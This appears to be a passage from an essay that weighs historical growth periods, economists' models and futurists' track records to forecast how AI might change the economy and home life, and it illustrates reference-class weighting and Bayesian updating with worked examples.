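| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
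|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next growth mode brings a similar jump, the economy would double every one to two weeks. In Hanson's later summary, *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias, the change comes within a century or so and takes less than five years.

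One part of this model can already be checked. Hanson expected the world to be moving towards doubling its output every 6.3 years, which is growth of more than 11 percent a year. Instead, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4 percent a year. Hanson's second version of the model matches the historical data almost as well, but its next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years, and the change could come at any time between 1963 and 2162.

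David Roodman replaced the separate modes with one rule: the larger the economy, the faster it grows. In a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, he fitted this rule to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. It can be written as:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

Here s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is steady, and if B is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output should raise the growth rate by nearly half. Extended into the future, the rule gives infinite output in about 2047. Roodman knows this is impossible and takes it as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse. He recalls a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues that extended a similar curve for population and got an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November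 2026. That date has passed, and the world's population is a little over 8 billion.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives a reason why growth sped up for 10,000 years and then held steady for 150 years in the richest countries. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Then families in rich countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, which broke the cycle. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI workers even if people don't have more children.

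In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates at least a 10 percent chance of explosive growth this century, meaning that world output grows by more than 30 percent a year and doubles in under three years. He puts the chance that human-level AI arrives in time at more than 30 percent and the chance that explosive growth follows at more than a third, then multiplies the two. He also estimates at least a 25 percent chance that growth slows until the world economy takes about 50 years to double.

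Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues that the past two centuries are the exception. In a 2021 essay he calculated that if the economy grew 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would have to contain more than one economy the size of today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at the recent rate must therefore end, through explosion, stagnation or collapse. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, considers the possibility that growth rose in jumps instead of smoothly. Someone who believes that would still have to ask whether another jump is coming.

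The atom calculation is correct but has little bearing on the next 50 years. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would be 2.7 times its present size in 2076, which breaks no physical law.

The data are a bigger problem. Hanson's series has 54 estimates for two million years. Roodman's first two estimates are 5,000 years apart, and the earliest is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence for steady acceleration and was sceptical. In an online discussion, he suggested that growth before modern times may have been irregular, under a rough ceiling. Roodman replied that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no better than verbal argument. He also accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, which may all be over.

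Recent growth also fits the theory badly. Output in the nineteenth century was much higher than Roodman's model predicted from earlier data, and output since 1990 has been lower than predicted. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which should have raised its growth rate by nearly half under the theory, but didn't.

Even if forecasters correctly predict faster growth, they might learn little about how home life will change. Until about 1800, most extra output went to feeding more people at the same low standard of living. The farming economy grew hundreds of times faster than the hunting economy, but most farming families lived much as their grandparents had.

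### AI that does the inventing and the work

Other forecasters rely less on ancient history than on a feedback loop that earlier technologies lacked:

1. Companies spend money on computer chips and on better AI.
2. The AI does work that people used to do, including research.
3. Output rises and technology improves, including the chips and the AI.
4. Companies spend part of the extra output on still more chips and better AI.

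Electric motors helped factories make more electric motors, but people still had to design the motors and run the factories. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, simulates a loop in which AI can take over this human work too. It leaves out some obstacles, such as a shortage of good training data, and treats the economy's tasks as a fixed list, so people never move on to new kinds of work.

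Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make three arguments for explosive growth. The first is that once machines can do all the work, growth speeds up if:

β + λ/φ > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when firms have 1 percent more machines, and λ/φ is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises 1 percent. A second factory with identical robots should make as much as the first, which would put β near 1. Bloom et al. estimated how quickly ideas get harder to find, and their estimates imply that λ/φ is about 0.32, so growth would speed up even if β were only 0.7. A shortage of land, energy or minerals could push β below 0.7.

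The second argument assumes that technology stops improving altogether. The economy could still grow more than 30 percent a year if AI workers were cheap enough:

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of income that people save and invest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing power equal to a human brain's costs about $15,000 per worker. At that cost, saving 20 percent of income would be enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. But the formula leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out machines, even though their cost estimate assumes that a chip lasts only three years. Replacing a third of the chips every year would take a large part of the savings.

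Their third argument is that even a one-off gain could produce explosive growth for a while. If automation tripled output in four years, growth would average almost 32 percent a year before slowing.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources, slow technical progress, people's preference for human-made goods, and the failure of earlier revolutions to speed up growth. They think most are unlikely to be decisive. Regulation could be, but they think that would usually take lasting cooperation among governments worldwide. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warn that this estimate relies on extending models far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Both forecasts could be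 right, because 2100 is more than 70 years away.

The loop may also be much slower than its fastest parts. AI can propose a better chip in an afternoon, but a chip factory takes years to build, and any step that still needs people or physical experiments can slow the whole loop. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can still explode despite such bottlenecks, but only if automation advances fast enough. Nobody has yet observed the whole loop, so forecasters have to use their judgement to estimate its speed.

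#### Kitchens, commutes and clinics

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He didn't expect a larger speedup because cells, animals and patients take time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar claim about technology in general. If a century of discoveries does arrive in ten years, new software could reach people within days, but most of what changed homes in the early period was physical.

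Self-driving cars would spread slowly. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and have nearly 290 million on the road. If every new one drove itself from 2030, it would take about nine years for half the vehicles on the road to be self-driving. Shared robotaxis could speed this up because each one serves many passengers.

Household robots would start from a tiny base. Manufacturers shipped about 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of roughly 64,000 a year. If that rate doubled every year and every robot went to an American home, it would still take about ten years for half of American households to have one. The robots would also have to become useful and affordable, though good AI should help with both.

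Medicines have to go through trials. Amodei responds that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect needs fewer patients and less time. That is plausible for a cancer treatment, but less so for a pill taken to prevent dementia 20 years later. Cheap medical advice could reach people much sooner, since most of them already have a phone.

If a century's worth of discoveries were made in a decade, they might therefore take two or three decades to reach most homes. That would still be much faster than in the early period, when the flush toilet took 60 years to go from 15 to 90 percent of homes. But this estimate depends on the discoveries being made within a decade.

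### Counting tasks instead of years

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, starts from what AI does to individual tasks. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each one. The 2024 draft used roughly these numbers:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7 percent

Acemoglu estimates that AI could help with about 20 percent of work, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that within ten years. It would cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27 percent, and labour makes up 57 percent of their total cost. The draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) puts the resulting rise in total factor productivity at no more than 0.71 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's preferred figure is lower,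 at about 0.05 points a year according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, because the early experiments covered easy tasks.

The formula includes no historical period, but its numbers come from the recent past. The 27 percent is the average from two early experiments, one on writing and one on customer service. The 23 percent comes from a study of whether it would pay firms to use AI that recognises images.

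*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses newer evidence for the saving per task in Acemoglu's formula. In its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, people who used AI earned 81 percent more per minute than those who didn't. Each year of progress in AI cut the time a task took by another 8 percent. Five more years of this would make people 2.75 times as productive as they are without AI, a cost saving of about 64 percent. With 64 percent in place of 27, the formula gives a gain of only 1.7 percent over ten years. Even if AI did these tasks for free, the gain would be 2.6 percent.

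The result therefore depends mainly on the first two numbers, the amount of work AI can do and the share of it firms will hand over. A forecaster who thinks AI will spread quickly to half of all work will get a much larger answer from the same formula, whatever the saving per task.

#### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed version of this method for the United States. The five economists, writing for Anthropic, compare three sets of assumptions about 2030 without giving probabilities. They assume the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI.

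| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in total output | 2.4% a year | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent depending on the scenario. Korinek and his colleagues put this share at about 1.4 percent in mid-2026, so it would have to grow about threefold in the modest scenario and 21-fold in the extreme one. The scenarios' paths barely differ before 2028.

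People return to comparisons with earlier technologies when they explain the results. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) likens the modest scenario to the internet and the substantial one to the internet and electricity arriving at once, and finds no precedent for the extreme one. The comparison for the substantial scenario is about right, because an extra 8.3 percent of output by the start of 2030 is roughly 2.3 percentage points a year from mid-2026, and Aghion and Bunel's electricity and digital waves add up to 2.1. Diane Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, compares the extreme scenario with China's growth over the past 25 years, but China averaged less than 10 percent a year, so the scenario goes well beyond that too.

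Several of the model's inputs also come from historical periods. Its assumption of 2 percent growth without AI is based on productivity growth since the Second World War. Its estimates of productivity gains start from early trials of AI, as Acemoglu's did. The economists assumed shares of work done with AI in 2030 that are lower than the recent pace of adoption would imply, partly because older technologies spread slowly.

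Forecasters also have to choose a period for estimating how many new kinds of work will appear. Korinek and colleagues cite research showing that from 1947 to 1987 the economy created about as many new tasks for people as machines took over, but from 1987 to 2017 it created only about half as many as machines took over. The modest scenario uses the later ratio, and the extreme one assumes no new tasks. A forecaster who used the earlier ratio would expect automation to reduce workers' share of income much less.

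The feedback loop has almost no effect in the extreme scenario, where AI's contribution to research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. In the model, AI raises research spending only by the same percentage as it raises total output, the extra ideas take decades to build up, and better ideas don't improve the AI. Any self-improvement by AI is already included in the assumed productivity gains. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside economist who read a draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technical progress, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

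For most families, the effects would come through their jobs. In the extreme scenario, employment in office, professional and sales work would fall by more than a fifth by 2030, a loss of about 13 in every 100 workers across the whole workforce. In the early period, farming took an average of 25 years to lose the same share. Pay in office, professional and sales work would be 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while pay in all other occupations would be about a third higher. Total labour income would hardly change, so nearly all the extra output would go to the owners of capital.

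The scenarios contain no forecast for homes. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and assigns no value to what AI does for people at home, such as planning meals or answering medical questions. An economist using the same method for electricity in 1900 would have counted the savings on factory power and office lighting but not the value of home refrigerators.

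## How can a forecaster weigh several periods?

A forecaster can test the habit of relying on one period by looking at earlier forecasters who did so. The futurologists Kahn and Wiener are a good case because they wrote near the end of the fast years. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed 100 innovations they expected.

### People who projected their own times

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) scored the list of forecasts from *The Year 2000* with the help of eight experts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a review for Open Philanthropy, the judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 45 percent of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating indicated the innovation had appeared. The judges gave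 their best ratings to cheap long-distance communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but no more than half were right in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials and lifestyle. Albright asks whether Moore's Law had made computing easier to predict. Computing and communication were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could extend those trends.

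Transport also seemed to follow a trend. Kay points out that people normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner in 1939 and could fly across in six hours by 1969. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected an even faster crossing by 1999, but it was no faster, and only the seats and service had improved.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts on the list. Muehlhauser doubts they meant only that most of the forecasts had a good chance, because they gave odds of between one to five and five to one to the "less likely" innovations on a second list in the book. They must therefore have given the items on the main list a chance above five in six.

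Muehlhauser adds that a score of 45 percent is hard to interpret because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations. Some of the forecasts were also vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and the judges disagreed about them. But the differences between fields matter more here than the overall score. The pace of the fast years was a poor guide to transport and lifestyle, and a forecaster who assumed slow change everywhere would have missed the computer.

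The inventor Ray Kurzweil projected that change would accelerate, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he made predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil*, recruited volunteers to score 172 of the 2009 predictions, and he later had 34 volunteers score 105 statements for 2019. The 2019 figures below come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. The last three rows, which leave out ambiguous cases, come from a study of non-fiction by three science fiction writers that Karnofsky commissioned and reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

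| Forecaster | Years ahead | Right or partly right | Wrong or partly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | 33 | about 45% | about 55% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 (first group of judges) | 10 | 42% | 46% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 (second group of judges) | 10 | 30% | 57% |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | 20 | 24% | 67% |
| Isaac Asimov | 30 or more | 44% | 56% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 30 or more | 47% | 53% |
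| Robert Heinlein | 30 or more | 32% | 68% |

Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as right. Many of his errors for 2019 concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so realistic that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room. The judges thought his best prediction for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue, which could come true without any acceleration.

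Luu, a software engineer who has reviewed the records of famous futurists, is harsher. An admirer had cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions as showing 86 percent accuracy, but Luu scored the list himself and found 7 percent. He blames Kurzweil's assumption that progress speeds up in almost every field. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual rise at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The American figure is close to the average for the whole late period, so a forecaster who extended that period's trend would have done much better.

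The gap between 7 and 42 percent shows how much these scores depend on who chooses and judges the predictions. Karnofsky is more forgiving and thinks people often get 40 to 50 percent of interesting long-range predictions right. Asimov, for example, predicted in 1964 that people would read documents and books on their phone screens by 2014. Karnofsky thinks forecasters' worse fault is presenting their predictions with too much confidence.

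Most of the errors in the table come from expecting too much, but forecasters can also expect too little. *Futurism's Track Record*, which reports its author's impressions rather than a survey, argues that educated opinion nearly always underestimates what will become technically possible. It says futurists judge this better, but expect things too soon and predict social consequences poorly. The expert panel that gave AI a 60 percent chance of helping to solve a famous mathematics problem by 2040 underestimated what was technically possible. Someone forecasting daily life should worry more about the futurists' mistakes, since daily life depends on timing and on what people do with a technology.

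### Reference class tennis

Because a single period can mislead, forecasters naturally argue for a better one. This usually leads to "reference class tennis," which *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a 2013 essay by Luke Muehlhauser, describes as ending with each person keeping the reference class they started with.

His main example is a dispute between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, over how to forecast very advanced AI. Yudkowsky thinks past cases are a good guide to ordinary projects, which resemble each other and tend to overrun. When the underlying causes change, he expects people who rely on past cases to end up just arguing about which cases are similar. In that situation, he would instead reason about the causes and draw only loose conclusions. Hanson replies that inventing new theories about distant things is far too easy, so forecasters should prefer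 categories that many researchers have already found useful.

Yudkowsky also objects that a single class gives answers that are too precise, such as that the next growth mode will have a doubling time of between a month and a year. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's early model, which predicted that the world economy would already be growing much faster than it is. But imprecise conclusions are hard to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it difficult to learn much from old long-range forecasts, partly because so many were too imprecise to judge.

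The thread *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future* also ended with one participant conceding that they were "just playing reference class tennis". To avoid this, the other had suggested combining many ways of dividing up the past but giving less weight to contrived ones. The participant who saw no fundamental change since ancient Rome thought that a drug that reliably made people happy might be such a change. The other replied that this category seemed designed to exclude the past changes, so it deserved little weight.

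The same test is useful for AI. "American homes since 1970" is a simple class, while somebody would have to build "inventions since 1970 that people use on a screen, except those that changed how they meet their partners" to reach a particular answer.

### Saying which comparison is meant

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2021 essay about 2026, thinks much of this confusion comes from the phrase "outside view". His essay *Taboo "Outside View"* lists things he has heard people call by that name, including counting how often similar events happened, extending a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The rest gain credibility from the good reputation that reference classes earned in forecasting research.

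He advises people to stop using the phrase and say exactly what they are doing. Three common arguments about AI then look quite different from each other:

- "AI is like electricity" is an analogy, because it relies on one case.
- "American income has grown 2 percent a year for 150 years, so it will continue to" extends a trend.
- "Technologies took an average of 45 years to reach a new country" uses a reference class, with 15 technologies and 166 countries.

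All three can be useful. The third is based on the most cases, but it provides little information about the effects the technologies had once they arrived.

A critical review posted under Kokotajlo's essay argues that people misuse plenty of good terms, and that it is enough to ask what someone means by "outside view". Kokotajlo replied that this milder advice is sensible, though he stands by his own. The two hardly differ in practice. Either way, someone who says that "history suggests" AI will change life slowly should name the years, the place and the measure.

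### Giving periods weights

Muehlhauser's answer to reference class tennis is to use several classes and give each a weight. A forecast of AI's effect on daily life could follow these steps:

1. Choose a measure that somebody could check later, such as income per person in 2051.
2. List the periods, with their years and countries, and the rate of change in each.
3. Give each period a weight and write down the reason for it.
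4. Combine the results.
5. Change the weights and see how far the answer moves.

*Combining forecasts*, a set of course notes on forecasting by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt, gives a principled way to set the weights. His question was whether the memoir *Will* would be among Amazon's three best-selling non-fiction books the following week. It had been first the week before. Five of 15 books in the top three had stayed there for another week, but only one of five books in first place had stayed in the top three. The top-three group had more cases, but the first-place books were more like *Will*.

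Steinhardt's weights take both into account:

weight ∝ 1 ÷ (mismatch² + sampling error²)

Mismatch is how far the true rate for the class might be from the true rate for the case at hand. Sampling error is how far the observed rate might be from the class's true rate because the class has few cases. His four classes together gave a 34 percent chance.

The formula shows why more historical data would do little to settle the argument about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that luck makes average growth in the late period uncertain by half a percentage point, but that growth in the coming decades could differ from it by 2 points because AI is different. The sum in the formula is then 2² + 0.5², or 4.25, and luck accounts for only 0.25 of it. Even data that removed all the uncertainty from luck would raise the period's weight by only about 6 percent. A second period with the same uncertainty from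 luck but a mismatch of 3 points would get less than half the weight of the first, so the weights depend mostly on how similar the forecaster thinks each period is to the future.

Even without AI, average growth can drift from one era to the next. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, developed ranges for long-run forecasts that allow for this drift. A forecaster who assumes that average American growth is fixed at 2 percent will give too narrow a range.

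Steinhardt nonetheless recommends choosing the weights by intuition after practising with the formula, partly because classes often overlap. The 1940s and 1950s belong to both the early period and the postwar boom, and the early period also includes electricity's productivity surge in the 1920s. A forecaster who gives all three equal weight as separate classes counts some years more than once.

Kokotajlo dislikes weights chosen by intuition. He says that the psychologist Philip Tetlock does not advise averaging several methods this way, and that Tetlock's forecasting tournaments do not support it. Muehlhauser reads Tetlock differently, and says that the best political forecasters in an earlier study tended to combine several approaches. Giving a written reason for each weight partly answers Kokotajlo's complaint, since a critic can reject the reason, but the numbers are still guesses.

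The weights should depend on the measure. A forecaster might give the early and late periods similar weights for income, which grew at about the same rate in both. For life expectancy at birth, the early period deserves much less weight, because its gains came partly from preventing infant deaths, and few of those are left to prevent. If the early period's 25-year gain of 9.3 years gets a weight of 0.2 and the late period's gain of 4.1 years gets 0.8, the forecast is a gain of 5.1 years over 25 years.

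Muehlhauser adds a last step, which is to adjust the combined estimate for something specific that the reference classes leave out. In his example, he chooses a restaurant based on reviews, a friend's opinion and his own past tastes, then eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. None of his sources accounted for the fruit, so he should change his choice. A forecaster might similarly lower an estimate for medicine because trials take years, but shouldn't do so after already giving the late period extra weight for that reason.

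### An illustrative example

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much richer the average American will be in 25 years and considers three rates of growth in income per person. The rates and weights are invented to show the method, not to recommend a forecast.

| Growth a year | Reason for including it | Weight | Income after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Roughly the American average for 150 years | 0.6 | 1.64 times today's |
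| 3% | Close to the pace of the 1960s | 0.3 | 2.09 times |
| 10% | AI does most work, including research | 0.1 | 10.83 times |

The last rate is well short of explosive growth. The forecaster gives it a weight of 0.1 because the argument for it is serious but no leading economy has sustained it for 25 years.

The median outcome is 1.64 times today's income, because the 2 percent row has more than half the weight. The mean is 0.6 × 1.64 + 0.3 × 2.09 + 0.1 × 10.83, or 2.70 times today's income, which isn't close to the result in any row. The 10 percent row has a tenth of the weight but accounts for about 40 percent of the mean.

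Averaging the growth rates first would give a different answer. The weighted average rate of 3.1 percent multiplies income by 2.15 over 25 years. Forecasters who report only "about 3 percent growth" may therefore hide a small chance of much faster growth.

The next table shows how the answers move with the weights.

| Weights on 2%, 3% and 10% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.64 | 2.70 |
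| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 1.64 | 3.59 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 2.09 | 2.76 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 2.09 | 4.53 |

Most changes in the weights leave the median the same, but it jumps when the weight on 2 percent growth falls below half. The mean depends mainly on the row with the fastest growth, and rises by about 0.09 for every percentage point of weight that moves from 2 percent growth to 10 percent. Two forecasters who differ only on whether to give the 10 percent row a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 will report the same median but quite different means.

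Which figure to use depends on the decision. A family deciding how much to save might reasonably plan around the median, but would also want to know how the extra income would be shared. A government deciding how to prepare for AI should look at the whole list, because a one in ten chance of income growing more than tenfold would matter even if it did not change the median.

The example also assumes that one of the three rates will hold for all 25 years. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay describes research on a similar problem in statistics, in which the usual way of averaging models did worse than expected because it assumed that exactly one model was right. Methods that allowed for mixtures of models did better. Growth could also follow more than one rate. If income grew 2 percent a year for 15 years while firms reorganised, and then 10 percent a year for ten years, it would reach 3.49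 times today's level, which falls in the wide gap between the second and third rows.

### Changing the weights as evidence arrives

A forecaster can revise the weights by asking how well each period would have predicted what happened. Take two possible trends for growth in output per hour, 2.8 percent a year, as in 1947 to 1973, and 1.5 percent, as in 2007 to 2019. Suppose yearly growth scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so that about two years in three fall within 1.5 points of the trend. The rule for updating is:

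new odds = old odds × ratio

ratio = exp(((g − 1.5)² − (g − 2.8)²) ÷ (2 × 1.5²))

Here g is the growth observed in one year, and exp(x) is 2.718 raised to the power x. The ratio is how much more likely that year's growth would be under the faster trend than the slower one.

If growth is 2.7 percent, Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025, the calculation is (1.44 − 0.01) ÷ 4.5, or 0.32, and the ratio is about 1.4. Someone who thought the two trends equally likely would now give the faster one a 58 percent chance. One good year is therefore weak evidence for the faster trend, even though 2.7 percent is very close to it, because growth varies so much that the slower trend also produces many good years.

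Five years averaging 2.7 percent would multiply the odds by about 1.37 five times, or by about 5 in total. The person who began at even odds would then give the faster trend an 83 percent chance. Someone who began at 25 percent would reach 62 percent, so the gap between them would narrow from 25 to 21 percentage points.

Growth of 2.15 percent, halfway between the two trends, leaves the odds unchanged. Actual growth has averaged close to that since 2019, so those years hardly help a forecaster choose between the trends.

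The 5 to 1 shift in the odds depends on the five years being independent, and they may not be. For example, if Luck is right about surplus workers, several years of fast growth had the same cause. If the five years provide only as much information as two independent years, the odds shift by about 1.9 to 1.

A forecaster would learn more from events that are much more likely if change resembles one period than if it resembles the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a tenth of American homes will have a useful chore robot by 2032 if change at home resembles the early period, and a 5 percent chance if it resembles the late one. (These numbers are also invented.) Seeing the robots would shift the odds 10 to 1 towards the early period. Not seeing them would shift the odds only about 1.9 to 1 towards the late one, because they might well have been absent in either case.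 Writing such predictions down beforehand makes it harder to reinterpret the periods afterwards.

### Periods that nobody listed

Weighting cannot make up for a reference class that nobody thought of. Steinhardt's forecast for the autobiography *Will* used four classes, all based on sales rank. The highest probability from any class was 50 percent, so no weighted average could exceed that. One of his colleagues put the chance well above 50 percent, because autobiographies often stay near the top for a while and this one had been especially well received. The colleague turned out to be right.

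More evidence doesn't solve this problem either. A forecaster who gives 10 percent growth a weight of zero will still give it zero after any number of extraordinary years, because the rule multiplies the old odds and zero times anything is zero. If productivity grew 8 percent in one year, the calculation for two trends would favour 2.8 percent over 1.5 percent by about 29 to 1. But 8 percent is more than three standard deviations above even the faster trend, so the sensible conclusion would be that neither trend fits.

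Kahn and Wiener understood this difficulty better than their list suggests. Muehlhauser quotes their warning that a projection without surprises may be the most probable of a thousand possibilities and still have much less than a 1 percent chance of coming true. They also expected at least one turning point in any period of several decades.

A forecaster can reserve some weight for "none of these", which is a useful way to admit that the listed periods may all be poor guides. That weight can't go into the mean, because nobody knows what growth rate or what kind of home to assign to it. The forecaster should also check now and then whether any of the listed periods would have predicted recent events.
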